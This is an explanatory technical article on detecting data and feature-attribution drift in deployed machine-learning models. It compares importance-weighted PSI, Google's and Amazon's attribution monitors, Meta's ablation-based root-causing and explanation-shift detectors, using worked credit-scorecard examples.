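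IBM and Microsoft use importance to choose which features to measure. IBM's *Feature drift evaluation metric* covers only important features. According to IBM's *Configuring drift v2 evaluations*, users can select these features themselves or upload a list, and the tool detects them automatically if users have set up SHAP explanations. Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* lets users limit drift monitoring to the N most important features if they use the training data as the reference.

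The table applies these rules to three features of an imaginary credit model. The importance threshold for the four-quadrant rule is assumed to lie between the second and third features.

| Feature | Importance | PSI | Importance × PSI | Four quadrants | Top two features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit utilisation | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.048 | Green | PSI of 0.08 |
| Recent enquiries | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.060 | Red | PSI of 0.20 |
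| Browser version | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 | Yellow | Not measured |

Ranking the features by PSI alone puts the browser version first and credit utilisation last. Ranking them by the product of PSI and importance puts recent enquiries first and the browser version last. The four quadrants also treat recent enquiries as the most urgent, but they give a warning for the browser version and none for credit utilisation, even though credit utilisation has the larger product.

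### Testing the product on a linear model

For a linear model, one can calculate exactly how much each feature has moved the average prediction, and see whether the product gives the same order. If f = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, then

change in average prediction = sum over features of bⱼ × (live mean of xⱼ − reference mean of xⱼ).

This holds no matter how the features are correlated. Characteristic analysis is the special case in which each bin is a yes-or-no feature and the bin's points are its coefficient.

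In the scorecard f = 2.9 + 4 × card + 0.2 × online, the importance is 2 for card and 0.1 for online. If both shares rise from 50% to 75%, both PSIs are 0.27, and multiplying importance by PSI gives 0.55 for card and 0.027 for online. The average prediction changes by 1 point because of card and 0.05 points because of online. Both ratios are 20 to 1, so the product weights the two drifts correctly in this example.

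It works here because the two features have drifted by the same amount. Suppose the scorecard also adds 1.6 points if the applicant rents a home, and half the reference applicants do, which gives this feature an importance of 0.8. If the share with a card rises only to 62.5% while the share of renters rises to 75%, the card feature moves the average prediction by 4 × 0.125 = 0.5 points and the renting feature moves it by 1.6 × 0.25 = 0.4 points. But the PSI for card is now only 0.064, so the products of PSI and importance are 0.13 for card and 0.22 for renting, which ranks renting first even though it has the smaller effect on the average prediction.

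Multiplying importance by PSI puts the two features in the wrong order because the PSI of a small shift grows roughly with its square. Halving the shift cuts the PSI to about a quarter, but only halves the effect on the average prediction. Total variation distance, one of the measures IBM uses, works better here because for a yes-or-no feature it is the change in the share. The products are then 2 × 0.125 = 0.25 for card and 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 for renting, which is the right order.

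The exact answer for a linear model is also a product. If importance is the average absolute SHAP value, the answer is importance times the change in the feature's mean, divided by the feature's average distance from its mean in the reference data, and multiplied by the sign of the coefficient. For card in the first example, that is 2 × 0.25/0.5 = 1 point. This is as easy to compute as the product with PSI, so a team with a linear model has no reason to use PSI in the product.

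Importance and PSI are never negative, so their product can't show whether a feature's drift raises or lowers the predictions. Suppose another feature has a coefficient of −4, and its share also rises from 50% to 75%. It cancels the effect of card, so the average prediction stays the same, but each feature has a product of 0.55. Some dashboards add up the products to get a total for the model, which here would be 1.1. Arize tells users to find the direction of the drift by checking which bins have gained or lost cases.

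**Position in the range.** Importance is one number for the whole feature, even if the model responds strongly in one part of the range and weakly in another. In the OCC's example, borrowers who spend less than 5% of their income on debt get 83 points and those who spend 5–6% get 73. If 5% of all borrowers move from the first group to the second, the average score falls by 0.5 points and the PSI is 0.02. Borrowers who spend 12–20% get 51 points and those who spend more than 20% get 48. If 5% of all borrowers move from the first of these groups to the second, the average score falls by only 0.15 points, but the PSI is 0.10 because the last group was small. When both PSIs are multiplied by the same importance, the second change still looks more than four times as serious, although it affects the average score less than a third as much.

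If two features are so correlated that they carry nearly the same information, a model may divide its reliance between them, and Arize warns that the split can be arbitrary. Suppose the imaginary credit model used two enquiry counts, one for the last three months and one for the last six, instead of a single feature. Each might have an importance of 0.15 and, with a PSI of 0.20, a product of 0.030. Credit utilisation would then top the list with 0.048, even though the two counts together may still move the predictions as much as the single feature did. Arize recommends inspecting correlated features as a group.

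Features can also change jointly while the distribution of each one stays almost the same. *Drifts Shifts and Instabilities to Quantify Scorecard Model Risk* (2025) gives an example with two attributes and 3,300 accounts. A rare combination of the two grows from 100 accounts to 142, and defaults in that group rise from 5 to 47, which raises the default rate of the whole portfolio from 4.0% to 5.2%. The PSI is only 0.0001 for one attribute and 0.0007 for the other, so multiplying them by any plausible importance would not make either stand out. The PSI of the combined attributes is higher, at 0.0047, but still far below any threshold in common use. Oracle offers a PSI for pairs of features, called crosstab PSI, where the user chooses one column to pair with each of the others. Checking every pair would be impractical for a large model, since 200 features make 19,900 pairs.

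A product such as 0.060 has no meaning on its own. SHAP importances for a credit model may be in percentage points of default risk, while tree gain is in units of the training loss, so a threshold that suits one won't suit the other. Arize advises against changing the definition of importance from week to week. The ranking of features can also depend on the drift score. If the three features in the table are yes-or-no features with an even split in the reference data, their Jensen-Shannon distances are about 0.10 for credit utilisation, 0.16 for recent enquiries and 0.32 for the browser version. Multiplying by importance gives 0.060, 0.047 and 0.006. Credit utilisation now ranks first, though the data and the model are the same. Fiddler's users can cause this change by switching to the other drift metric it offers.

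These errors matter less if a team uses the product of drift and importance as Arize suggests, to decide where to look first after the predictions have shifted. A browser update will still end up near the bottom of the list. The errors are more serious if the team sets an alarm on the product or checks only the first few features.

### Weighting and filtering

Weighting gives an unimportant feature a low score, while filtering stops the tool from measuring it. In the table, the browser version has a product of only 0.018, but its PSI of 0.90 is still listed. A monitor limited to the top two features never computes that PSI. If the browser version changed because somebody had broken the web form, the PSI in the weighted list could help someone find the fault.

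DataRobot lets users exclude a feature from the model's status or leave it untracked, and gives the two options similar names. Users can exclude a feature that they expect to drift, such as one with a seasonal pattern, and it stays on the chart without affecting the status. The tool tracks up to 25 features by default, which it selects automatically unless users choose them. It doesn't track the rest, even if their values are present in every request. Customers who run the software on their own machines can raise the limit to 200.

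Filtering saves computation and reduces noise, which is why Microsoft recommends monitoring only a subset of features in large models. If each feature is tested at the 5% significance level, tracking ten stable features instead of 200 cuts false alarms from an average of ten per check to one every two checks. When some unimportant feature is nearly always broken, as at Meta, monitoring every feature would overwhelm the engineers even if all the alarms were correct.

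But drift in many unimportant features can add up to a large change in predictions. Suppose a model has 200 features and the monitor tracks 25. A fault in a shared data source shifts the other 175, and each moves the average prediction by 0.01 percentage points in the same direction. Together they move it by 1.75 points, more than the card feature moved it in the earlier example, yet the monitor shows no drift in any feature it tracks. Measuring prediction drift would reveal the change, but to find the cause, the team would have to go back to the raw data, if it had kept them.

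Credit scorers traditionally also watch features that the model doesn't use. Siddiqi recommends the same comparison of old and new distributions for strong characteristics left out of the scorecard, because they can confirm whether applicant quality is really getting worse. Ketchbrook Analytics also advises lenders to recalculate periodically how well the unused attributes predict defaults, since one of them may have become worth adding. According to the OCC slides, such an analysis may find that excluded characteristics are more predictive than those in the model.

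Characteristic analysis can't do this, since an unused characteristic has no points. Multiplying drift by importance can't either, since an unused feature has zero importance. Someone has to compare the shares directly. A tool that selects features by their importance to the model tends to leave these features out, but users can sometimes add them by hand. For most models built on its own platform, DataRobot lets users track any supported feature in the project, including those the deployed model doesn't use.

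### When the importance is out of date

Teams usually calculate importance once, on the training data or another reference sample. But importance is an average over a dataset, and it depends on how much the feature varies there as well as on how strongly the model responds to it. It can therefore change when the data drifts, even if the model has not been retrained.

Suppose the scorecard adds 20 percentage points to the predicted risk of an applicant with a past bankruptcy, and 1% of the reference applicants have one. Shuffling this column changes the entry in about 2% of rows, so its importance is 0.4, compared with 2 for card. A recession then raises the share of applicants with a past bankruptcy to 10%, which raises the average prediction by 20 × 0.09 = 1.8 points. The PSI is 0.22, so the product is 0.4 × 0.22 = 0.09. If the share with a card elsewhere rises from 50% to 75% at the same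 time, that adds only 1 point to the average prediction, but the product for card is 0.55, six times as large as the product for bankruptcy.

Bankruptcy had low importance because bankruptcies were rare, and the drift is that they have become common. The old importance is therefore misleading just when the feature starts to matter. If the reference sample came from a month with no bankruptcies, the importance would be zero, and so would the product of importance and drift, however many bankrupt applicants came later. Characteristic analysis avoids this problem because it uses the points assigned to each bin, which don't depend on how common the bin was. A filter that keeps only the top N features makes the problem worse, because a feature that was too rare to reach the top N in the reference data can become common without the monitor ever measuring it.

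Concept shift can also change which features matter, and Arize warns that old importances may then rank them in the wrong order. This problem affects importances that depend on the outcome, such as DataRobot's permutation impact, which measures how much the model's error rises when a feature's values are shuffled. An importance based on the average change in the prediction depends only on the model and the inputs, so it stays the same under pure concept shift.

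Retraining changes the model, so the team then needs new importances. Under automatic selection, the set of monitored features may change too. When users replace a model, DataRobot stops tracking any selected feature that the new model doesn't support or include. A feature can disappear from the monitor because the new model doesn't use it, even if that feature still predicts the outcome.

Recalculating the importances on live data puts the features in the bankruptcy example in the right order. With 10% of applicants bankrupt, shuffling the bankruptcy column changes the entry in 18% of rows, and the column's importance rises from 0.4 to 3.6. The importance of card falls from 2 to 1.5, because three-quarters of applicants now have one and shuffling changes fewer entries. The products become 0.78 for bankruptcy and 0.41 for card. The rise in bankruptcy's importance is itself a sign of drift,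 and a team could monitor it directly.

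## How do tools track changes in the attributions themselves?

To measure attribution drift, a team recomputes attributions on live data instead of relying on earlier importances. It keeps the model frozen, computes attributions for a reference sample and a live sample, reduces each set of attributions to one number per feature, and compares the two sets of numbers.

Like the predictions, the attributions stay the same under pure concept shift. Nigenda and colleagues, who describe Amazon's version, call attribution drift an early, label-free signal of falling accuracy. That can be true only when whatever lowers accuracy also changes the model's inputs.

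### A lost feature at Google

*Monitoring feature attributions* (Taly and Sato, 2021), a post on Google's cloud blog, describes an alert received in October 2019 by Claudiu Gruia, a Google engineer whose models served billions of users a day. The alert was triggered when one feature, which the post calls F1, suddenly lost importance in a model that recommends content. The model's accuracy had also dropped sharply. A separate team generated F1, and an infrastructure migration had cut its coverage, the share of cases for which the feature has a value. Gruia quickly retrained the model. Two other features, F4 and F6, gained importance and replaced F1, which eliminated the drop in quality.

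The post announces attribution monitoring as a new function in a Google product, so it naturally describes a success. It doesn't report how much accuracy was lost or how often the same monitor had raised false alarms. A simple count of missing values would also have revealed the fault, but Meta's engineers silenced alerts of that kind because there were too many. Attributions have an advantage here because they can't fall much when a feature that the model hardly uses loses coverage.

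Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* lists common causes of changes in attributions. Some are changes in the world, such as a different mix of users or a new season. Many are engineering changes, such as new data sources, new logging formats and updates to another model whose output is used as a feature.

### Comparing the average size

Google's measure is the change in a feature's average absolute attribution:

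attribution drift of feature j = average of |φⱼ| on live data − average of |φⱼ| on reference data.

Users set an alert threshold for each feature. The result is in the units of the prediction, so a bank can read it as percentage points of default risk. Taly and Sato mention comparing the whole distributions of attributions instead, for example with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, but they chose the simpler method.

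A classifier with several classes has a separate set of attributions for each class. Taly and Sato recommend using the attributions for the class the model predicted in each case. If later decisions depend on one class, such as "fraud", they consider it reasonable to use the attributions for that class every time.

They list several advantages over comparing the features themselves. Every attribution is a number, whether the feature is an age, a postcode or an embedding (a list of numbers that represents something like a text or an image). A team can add up the attributions for all the numbers in an embedding and monitor the total. It can do the same for groups of related features, such as the city and school district in a model of house prices. This helps with the two correlated enquiry counts in the previous section, because the team can monitor their combined attribution regardless of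 how the model divides its reliance between them. The team should add the two attributions for each applicant before taking the absolute value, because their signs may differ.

Attributions can also change when features combine in new ways. In the small example from Shanbhag and colleagues, where f = xz + y + z, only the combinations of values change. With Shapley values computed against the reference rows, the average absolute attribution of x rises from 1.44 to 1.61 and that of z falls from 2.11 to 1.94, because the model multiplies x by z. Taly and Sato point out that each attribution in a linear model depends on one feature alone, so a purely joint change has no effect on the measure.

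They also say that a large change in attribution usually means a large change in the predictions, although changes in different features may cancel out. But the predictions can change a lot while the average absolute attribution stays the same. In the scorecard f = 2.9 + 4 × card + 0.2 × online, the card feature's attribution relative to the reference average is +2 for an applicant with a card elsewhere and −2 for one without, so its absolute value is 2 for everybody. If the share of applicants with a card rises from 50% to 75%, the average prediction rises by 1 point, but Google's measure is zero.

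The same thing can hide a loss of coverage like the one at Google. Suppose a fault removes the card data for 60% of applicants. If the pipeline fills the gaps with the average value, 0.5, those applicants' attributions become zero, and the average absolute attribution falls from 2 to 0.8. But if it fills the gaps with 0, as though none of them had a card, their attributions all become −2. The average absolute attribution is still 2, even though the average prediction has fallen by 1.2 points.

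Averaging the attributions with their signs would reveal both changes. The average for card would go from 0 to +1 in the first case and from 0 to −1.2 in the second, which is exactly the effect on the average prediction. But a signed average stays at zero if a feature's attributions spread out evenly from ±1 to ±3. Both averages take almost no extra computation once the attributions exist, so a team might as well use both.

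Taly and Sato also warn that drift in an important feature may be harmless, and that drift in a feature the model doesn't use may do great harm while its attribution stays at zero. They advise teams to monitor the features' distributions as well.

In Google's documentation for attribution monitoring, "training-serving skew" means that a feature's attributions in production differ from those in the training data, and "prediction drift" means that they have changed over time in production. The terms differ in the reference sample used, and they can cause confusion because neither refers to the distribution of the model's outputs. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* describes a newer version of the product, which lists drift in the outputs separately from changes in attribution.

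### Comparing the ranking

Amazon's SageMaker Model Monitor compares the order of the features instead of the size of their attributions. It uses normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure from search engine evaluation, where a relevant result counts for more near the top of the page. Nigenda and colleagues chose it because they wanted a measure that responds to changes in rank, and more strongly when an important feature falls.

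One first sorts the features by their importance on live data. Let a(f) be the importance of feature f on the reference data. Then

DCG = sum over positions i of a(feature in position i) / log₂(i + 1).

The divisor is 1 for the first position, 1.58 for the second and 2 for the third. The ideal value, iDCG, comes from the same calculation with the features in their reference order. NDCG is DCG / iDCG, so it equals 1 when the order has not changed.

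AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production*, a page from Amazon's cloud business, gives an invented example about college admissions. In the training data, the importances are 0.70 for the SAT score, 0.50 for the grade point average (GPA) and 0.05 for class rank. In the live data they are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70, so the order is reversed. This gives

DCG = 0.05/1 + 0.50/1.58 + 0.70/2 = 0.715,
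iDCG = 0.70/1 + 0.50/1.58 + 0.05/2 = 1.040,

and NDCG = 0.69. Amazon's tool raises an alert below 0.90. The table shows what other changes would do to the same three features.

| Order on live data | NDCG | Alert? |
|---|---|---|
| Class rank, GPA, SAT | 0.69 | Yes |
| GPA, class rank, SAT | 0.85 | Yes |
| GPA, SAT, class rank | 0.93 | No |
| SAT, class rank, GPA | 0.94 | No |
| SAT, GPA, class rank, every attribution a tenth of its old size | 1.00 | No |

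Swapping the two most important features doesn't trigger an alert. Scaling all the attributions by the same factor doesn't either, because the live attributions affect NDCG only through their order. If every attribution fell to a tenth of its former size, the model would be giving applicants much more similar scores, but NDCG would still be 1.

The loss of a single feature can also go undetected. If the importance of the SAT score fell from 0.70 to 0.06 and the other two stayed the same, SAT would drop only to second place, ahead of class rank at 0.05. NDCG would be 0.93, so there would be no alert even though the main feature's contribution had fallen by over 90%. A fault like the one at Google might go unreported, depending on how many other features were close behind F1.

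A swap at the top does trigger an alert if the two features' reference importances were far apart. In the recession example, the reference importances were 2 for card, 0.4 for bankruptcy and 0.1 for online, and NDCG falls to 0.74 when bankruptcy overtakes card. Card was five times as important as bankruptcy, while the SAT score was only 1.4 times as important as GPA. But if all features had the same importance on the reference data, NDCG would be 1 however their importances changed later.

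The measure has practical advantages. It has no units, so the same threshold can be used for a credit model and a house-price model. It also barely changes when unimportant features swap places at the bottom of the list, as they often do by chance in small samples.

An alert gives the combined score but doesn't name a feature, so an engineer would have to look elsewhere for the cause. The sample output in AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations* contains two such violations, with scores of 0.76 and 0.73. According to AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Feature Drift Analysis*, the monitoring jobs also publish each feature's overall SHAP value, so a customer can track each feature separately and would see the SAT score's importance fall.

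Nigenda and colleagues tested other parts of their system, including its overhead and its alarms for changes in bias between groups. They didn't report how often NDCG falls below 0.90 when a model is healthy or when its accuracy has dropped.

Microsoft uses the same measure in Azure Machine Learning and requires the training data as the reference. Attribution drift isn't part of the standard setup, which covers data drift, prediction drift and data quality. A sample configuration in Microsoft's *Monitor the performance of models deployed to production* sets the threshold at 0.9, the same as Amazon's.

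### What the cloud companies still offer

Amazon closed SageMaker Model Monitor to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, but Amazon plans no new features. On the same day it closed SageMaker Clarify, the service that computes the SHAP values. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* says that the open-source replacements cover attribution drift, but gives separate instructions only for data quality, model quality and bias. AWS's *Clarify availability change* advises customers to run the SHAP library themselves on a schedule. Clarify uses this library internally, so customers can get the same kind of attributions, but they have to write their own code to compare them and send alerts.

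Google's monitor gets its attributions from Vertex Explainable AI, which Google Cloud deprecated on 16 March 2026 and will shut down on 16 March 2027. For explanations, Google recommends open-source libraries such as SHAP instead. Google still lists attribution monitoring as a feature of the newer version of its monitoring product, but that version is only a preview. As of December 2025, Microsoft also labelled its attribution signal a preview and advised against using previews in production.

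None of the three companies cites inaccuracy as the reason, and Amazon is withdrawing its other monitoring functions at the same time. Still, a team that wants to monitor attribution drift now will probably have to build much of the system itself and choose its own summary and threshold.

### Finding corrupted features at Meta

*Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using Explainable AI* (Vishnampet, Shenoy and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's own system for the models that choose personalised advertisements. These models predict how likely a user is to respond to an item, and train continuously on the responses. If a corrupted feature raises the prediction for an item, Meta shows that item more often, and users respond less than predicted. The item and the responses then enter the training data, so a fault in one feature can damage later versions of the model.

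Responses usually arrive within minutes or hours, so Meta can soon check the predictions against them. It divides the number of responses the model predicted by the number that occurred. If the model predicts 1,100 clicks and users make 1,000, the ratio is 1.1. When the ratio is far from 1, Meta investigates, and the attributions help it find which of thousands of features caused the discrepancy.

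The investigators compare a sample taken during the anomaly with an earlier control sample. They found that the same hour on the previous day made a better control than the previous hour, because some features follow a daily cycle. They run both samples through the same saved copy of the model, which was not trained on either.

To measure a feature's importance for one prediction, they use feature ablation: they replace the feature's value with a fixed baseline value and run the model again. If p is the original probability and p̃ the new one, the attribution is

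w = log(p̃ / p) if p is above a fixed threshold,
w = log((1 − p̃) / (1 − p)) otherwise.

These formulas follow the loss function that such models usually minimise in training, but use the model's own prediction in place of the missing label. Suppose ablation raises a prediction from 2% to 4%, both below the threshold. The attribution is log(0.96/0.98), or about −0.02 with natural logarithms. The standard formula in the software library Meta used, 1 − p̃/p, would give −1, because the prediction has doubled. Meta's version gives little weight to changes among predictions that stay close to the predicted class.

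The baseline is the value that replaces missing data in training, such as an "unknown" category, so a missing value always receives an attribution of zero. This avoids the problem in the scorecard example, where filling missing values with 0 left the average absolute attribution unchanged. With 0 as the baseline, the card feature would receive 4 points for applicants who have a card and 0 for the rest. The average would fall from 2 to 0.8 after the fault, and would rise from 2 to 3 if the share of applicants with a card rose to 75%.

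The importance of a feature for the whole sample is

importance = coverage × median of |w| among the examples where w is not zero.

Coverage here is the share of examples in which ablating the feature changes the prediction. If coverage is 60% and the median is 0.05, the importance is 0.03. If half of the values then go missing, the importance falls to 0.015, even if the remaining values are as influential as before. The median limits the effect of outliers. If it included zeros, it would be zero for every feature with coverage below 50%.

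Vishnampet and colleagues use 10,000 examples per sample, the largest number that any of their models needed for stable results. Half of the examples in each sample come from all the items that the model scored and half from those that users saw. They rank the features by the absolute change in importance between the two samples and pass the top 30 to an expert.

The tests covered 11 cases of corruption, ten simulated on the same control data and one modelled on a real fault. A comparison method also ranked features, using the change in their correlation with the predictions, which doesn't require running the model again. The table groups the cases by type and shows how many corrupted features reached the top 30.

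| Corruption | Features corrupted | Found by ablation | Found by correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed values (3 cases) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Missing data, features chosen at random (2) | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Missing data, half important and half unimportant features (2) | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Lists of IDs with items removed or weights set to zero (3) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Corrupted embeddings (1) | 2 | 2 | No result |
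| Total | 22 | 15 | 7 of 20 |

Ablation found 68% of the corrupted features and correlation found 35%. On the ten cases that both methods covered, ablation found 13 of 20, or 65%. It found at least one corrupted feature in every case, while correlation did so in half of them. Vishnampet and colleagues consider finding at least one relevant because features that fail together usually have a common cause, and one feature may be enough to identify it.

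Ablation did worse than correlation when three randomly chosen features lost half of their data. It found only one of them, while correlation found all three. According to Vishnampet and colleagues, the features that ablation missed after a loss of data had been unimportant beforehand and lost data at the same time as important ones. They argue that such features do little damage on their own. When they removed all the data from features in the lower half of the importance ranking, the average prediction changed by 0.12% on average and by 1% at most.

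But that check covers only missing data, and the case modelled on a real fault shows that wrong data can be much worse. In that case, another model computed two embedding features and stored them in compressed form as integers. Their importances were only 0.0029 and 0.0082. Dividing the integers by ten made the decoded embeddings about 30,000 times as long, and the model's average prediction fell by 8.81%. The two features' importances rose to 0.63 and 1.18, the highest in the ranking.

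A monitor that relied on the old importances would have given these features low priority, and one limited to the most important features would probably not have measured them. Their importance had been low because their normal values hardly affected the predictions, so it was a poor guide to the effect of values 30,000 times as large. Recomputing the importances fixed this problem immediately. Meta also added a step to the model that rescales embeddings before combining them with other features.

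The results show how well ablation can locate a fault once somebody knows that something is wrong, but not how well it can detect one in the first place. Meta detects faults from the ratio of predicted to observed responses, which might have missed four of the 11 cases because the average prediction changed by less than 1%. The expert also receives 30 features each time, of which at most four were corrupted in these tests. That is a short list to check for a model with thousands of features, but most of the features on it would be false alarms if it were used as an automatic alert.

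The calculation takes much more computation than correlation, which uses values that Meta has already logged. For a model with about 1,000 features, ablating each feature in two samples of 10,000 examples takes 1,000 × 10,000 × 2 = 20 million runs of the model. Many computers can share the work because each example is independent. A bank's model with 200 features would need 4 million runs, which would be quick for a scorecard but not for a large neural network.

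Vishnampet and colleagues tried using the importances as an alarm. They computed them continuously over a sliding window of recent examples and compared each window with an earlier one. The alerts had low precision (the paper gives no figure) because it was hard to tell corrupted features from changes in users' behaviour and in the relation between features and responses. The paper's abstract calls the technique a cheap and effective way to monitor data pipelines, but the continuous system has proved useful mainly for saving time, because investigators already have the importances when the responses show that something is wrong.

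## Does comparing whole distributions of attributions detect more?

An average or a ranking can stay the same when the attributions change. In the card example, the average absolute attribution stays at 2, but the share of applicants whose attribution is +2 rather than −2 rises from 50% to 75%. Comparing the two distributions reveals this change.

Each case has an attribution vector, which lists one attribution per feature. Mougan and colleagues define explanation shift as a difference in the distribution of these vectors between reference data and live data. Each vector keeps a case's attributions together, so the comparison can include how attributions for different features vary together, which averages and rankings leave out.

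### Telling old attributions from new

Mougan and colleagues measure the shift by training a second classifier, the detector, to tell the two sets of vectors apart:

1. They freeze the model and compute attribution vectors for the live data and for held-out reference data, which the model did not see in training.
2. They label each reference vector 0 and each live vector 1.
3. They train the detector, usually a logistic regression, to predict these labels from the vectors.
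4. On vectors that they kept back from step 3, they compute the detector's AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a random live vector gets a higher score than a random reference vector, with a tie counting as half.

An AUC near 0.5 means the detector does no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means it separates the two sets perfectly. In the card example, the live applicant has a card and the reference applicant doesn't in 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5% of pairs. Half of all pairs are ties, and each tie counts as half, so the AUC is 0.375 + 0.25 = 0.625.

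In the thesis *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025), who was also lead author on the detector paper, proves that any detector's true AUC is exactly 0.5 if the two distributions are the same. The AUC measured on a sample will differ a little by chance. With 500 test cases on each side, values between about 0.46 and 0.54 are unremarkable. The thesis recommends the Brunner-Munzel test for deciding whether an AUC is too far from 0.5 to be due to chance. This test compares two sets of scores without assuming that their distributions have the same shape.

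An AUC of 0.5 does not prove that the distributions match, because a weak detector can score 0.5 when they differ. Suppose half of a feature's attributions are −1 and half are 1 in the reference data, while half are −3 and half are 3 in the live data. A logistic regression's scores either rise or fall steadily as the attribution increases. Half the live vectors therefore score above every reference vector and half score below, so the AUC is 0.5. A decision tree could separate the two sets perfectly by testing whether the attribution lies between −2 and 2.

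Logistic regression has the advantage that its coefficients help to identify the features responsible for the drift. Its score is a weighted sum of the attributions, so a feature with a coefficient of zero has no effect on how the detector distinguishes old data from new. In their 2023 preprint, Mougan and colleagues changed the relation between two features and left a third alone. The detector's coefficients were clearly different from zero for the first two features and close to zero for the third.

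But the size of a coefficient depends on the scale of the attributions. In the scorecard f = 2.9 + 4 × card + 0.2 × online, the attributions are ±2 for card and ±0.1 for online. If both shares rise from 50% to 75%, the coefficients of an unpenalised logistic regression are about 0.27 for card and 5.5 for online. Online therefore appears 20 times as responsible as card, although it moves the predictions a twentieth as much. Rescaling the attributions to the same spread would make the coefficients equal.

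The AUC has a similar problem. It is 0.625 whether only card or only online drifts. The detector ignores features the model doesn't use at all, but it doesn't give less weight to features the model hardly uses. A team that wants such weighting could use the Wasserstein distance to compare each feature's attributions. That distance is 1 percentage point for card and 0.05 percentage points for online. The definition of explanation shift allows any distance between distributions.

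### Inputs, attributions and predictions in order

In principle, attributions can't drift more than the inputs or less than the predictions. We can show this with the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between two distributions.

If the team explains both samples with the same model and the same reference data, an attribution is a function of the inputs. The event "card's attribution is +2" is therefore the same as the event "the applicant has a card elsewhere". In general, every event about the attributions is also an event about the inputs, with the same probability. So the largest difference in probability between the two samples over all events about the inputs is at least as large as the largest difference over events about the attributions.

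The prediction is the reference average plus the sum of the attributions, so the same argument applies again:

distance between inputs ≥ distance between attributions ≥ distance between predictions.

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, by which applying the same function to two samples can't make their distributions easier to tell apart. The inequality also holds for Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon divergence, and for the best AUC that any detector could reach. It doesn't hold for the Wasserstein distance, which depends on units. The card drift, for example, has a Wasserstein distance of 0.25 in the inputs but 1 in the predictions.

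Drift in a feature that the model ignores changes the inputs but not the attributions. In the example of two features that swap ranges, the attributions change but the predictions don't. Mougan Navarro proves that the distribution of predictions can't differ between two groups unless the distribution of attribution vectors also differs.

The ordering applies to whole vectors, and it can fail if one tests each feature separately. Mougan Navarro makes this point about two groups of people with the model f = x₁ − x₂, where each feature is the result of a fair coin toss. For drift, suppose the tosses are independent in the reference data but always match in the live data. Each feature is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each attribution is still equally likely to be −0.5 or +0.5, so tests of single features or single attributions detect no drift. But the predictions used to be −1, 0 or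 1, and now they are always 0.

### Why a smaller space can still detect more

The ordering applies to true distributions, but a monitor has only samples. A test on many features has to distinguish the drift from the sampling noise in all of them.

Suppose a linear model has 200 independent, normally distributed features but uses only one, and the average of that feature rises by 0.15 standard deviations. With 1,000 cases in each sample, a test at the 5% level that compares the average prediction will detect the change about 92% of the time. A single test that combines the differences in all 200 input averages will detect it about 14% of the time, because the other 199 features add noise and no signal. Testing each input separately, with a threshold corrected for 200 tests, will detect it 38% of the time. Comparing attributions works as well as comparing predictions here, because the attributions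 of the 199 unused features are always zero.

This advantage depends on which feature drifts. If one of the other 199 features drifted instead, the tests on the inputs could still detect it, but the other two never would.

A second reason is that simple tests can detect only some kinds of difference. If the model multiplies two features, a change in how they vary together affects each feature's attributions, so testing the attributions one variable at a time can detect it. The correlation experiment by Mougan and colleagues illustrates this.

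### Correlation and noise

They drew 50,000 pairs of independent, normally distributed features as reference data and 50,000 pairs with a correlation of 0.2 as new data. Each feature had the same distribution in both sets. The outcome was the product x₁x₂ plus a little noise, and the model was a set of boosted decision trees, which add up the answers of many small trees. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests gave these p-values:

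| What the test compares | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Attributions | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁵³ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴⁸ |

The contrast is this large because the inputs were tested one at a time. A direct test of the correlation between the inputs would also have detected the difference, since the two correlations are about 32 standard errors apart with samples this large.

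The result also doesn't show that attributions are better than predictions. If the model were exactly x₁x₂, fixing one feature would leave the expected prediction at zero, because the other feature averages zero. Fixing both would give the full prediction, which the two features share equally, so each attribution would be x₁x₂/2. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the predictions would then give the same result as a test on either attribution.

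Attributions have an advantage over predictions once the model also uses another feature. In their next experiment, Mougan and colleagues added an independent third feature, so that the outcome was x₁x₂ + x₃, and raised the correlation between the first two from 0 to 1 in steps. In the reference data, the product x₁x₂ has a standard deviation of 1, but adding x₃ raises the prediction's standard deviation to 1.41. A comparison of averages therefore needs about twice as many cases to detect a small change in the predictions as to detect the same change in the product. A detector that receives the attributions can ignore x₃.

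They also kept the outcome as x₁x₂ plus noise and raised the average of a third, unrelated feature by one standard deviation. The test on that feature found the change. The tests on predictions and attributions did not, which is the right result for a feature that doesn't affect the outcome.

### Following a growing shift

In the experiment with rising correlation, Mougan and colleagues scored each drift measure by how closely it followed the size of the shift. A score of 1 means the measure rose in a straight line as the shift grew.

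They did the same for a shift in real data. They trained models to predict income from US data on white people, then gradually added people from a group missing from the training data, such as Black people. Race was not one of the features. The table shows the scores.

| Measure | Rising correlation | New group, logistic regression | New group, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation shift | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
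| Predictions, Wasserstein | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Predictions, classifier | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Predictions, Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Ranking of attributions (NDCG) | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Inputs, classifier | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Inputs, Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Explanation shift did well on both tasks, but the Wasserstein distance between predictions did almost as well and takes much less computation. The simplest test of the inputs was as good as any on the new group task but useless on the correlation task. The scores don't measure how small a shift each method can detect or how often it raises a false alarm, since a measure that rises slowly but steadily would also score 1.

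Whether a classifier trained on inputs can detect a change in correlation depends on the type of classifier, so its score of 0.18 doesn't necessarily contradict the paper's summary, which lists this method as able to detect such a change. A logistic regression on the raw features has a true AUC of 0.5 here, because any weighted sum of the two features is centred on zero in both samples. A classifier that can model interactions between features, such as boosted trees, could detect the change.

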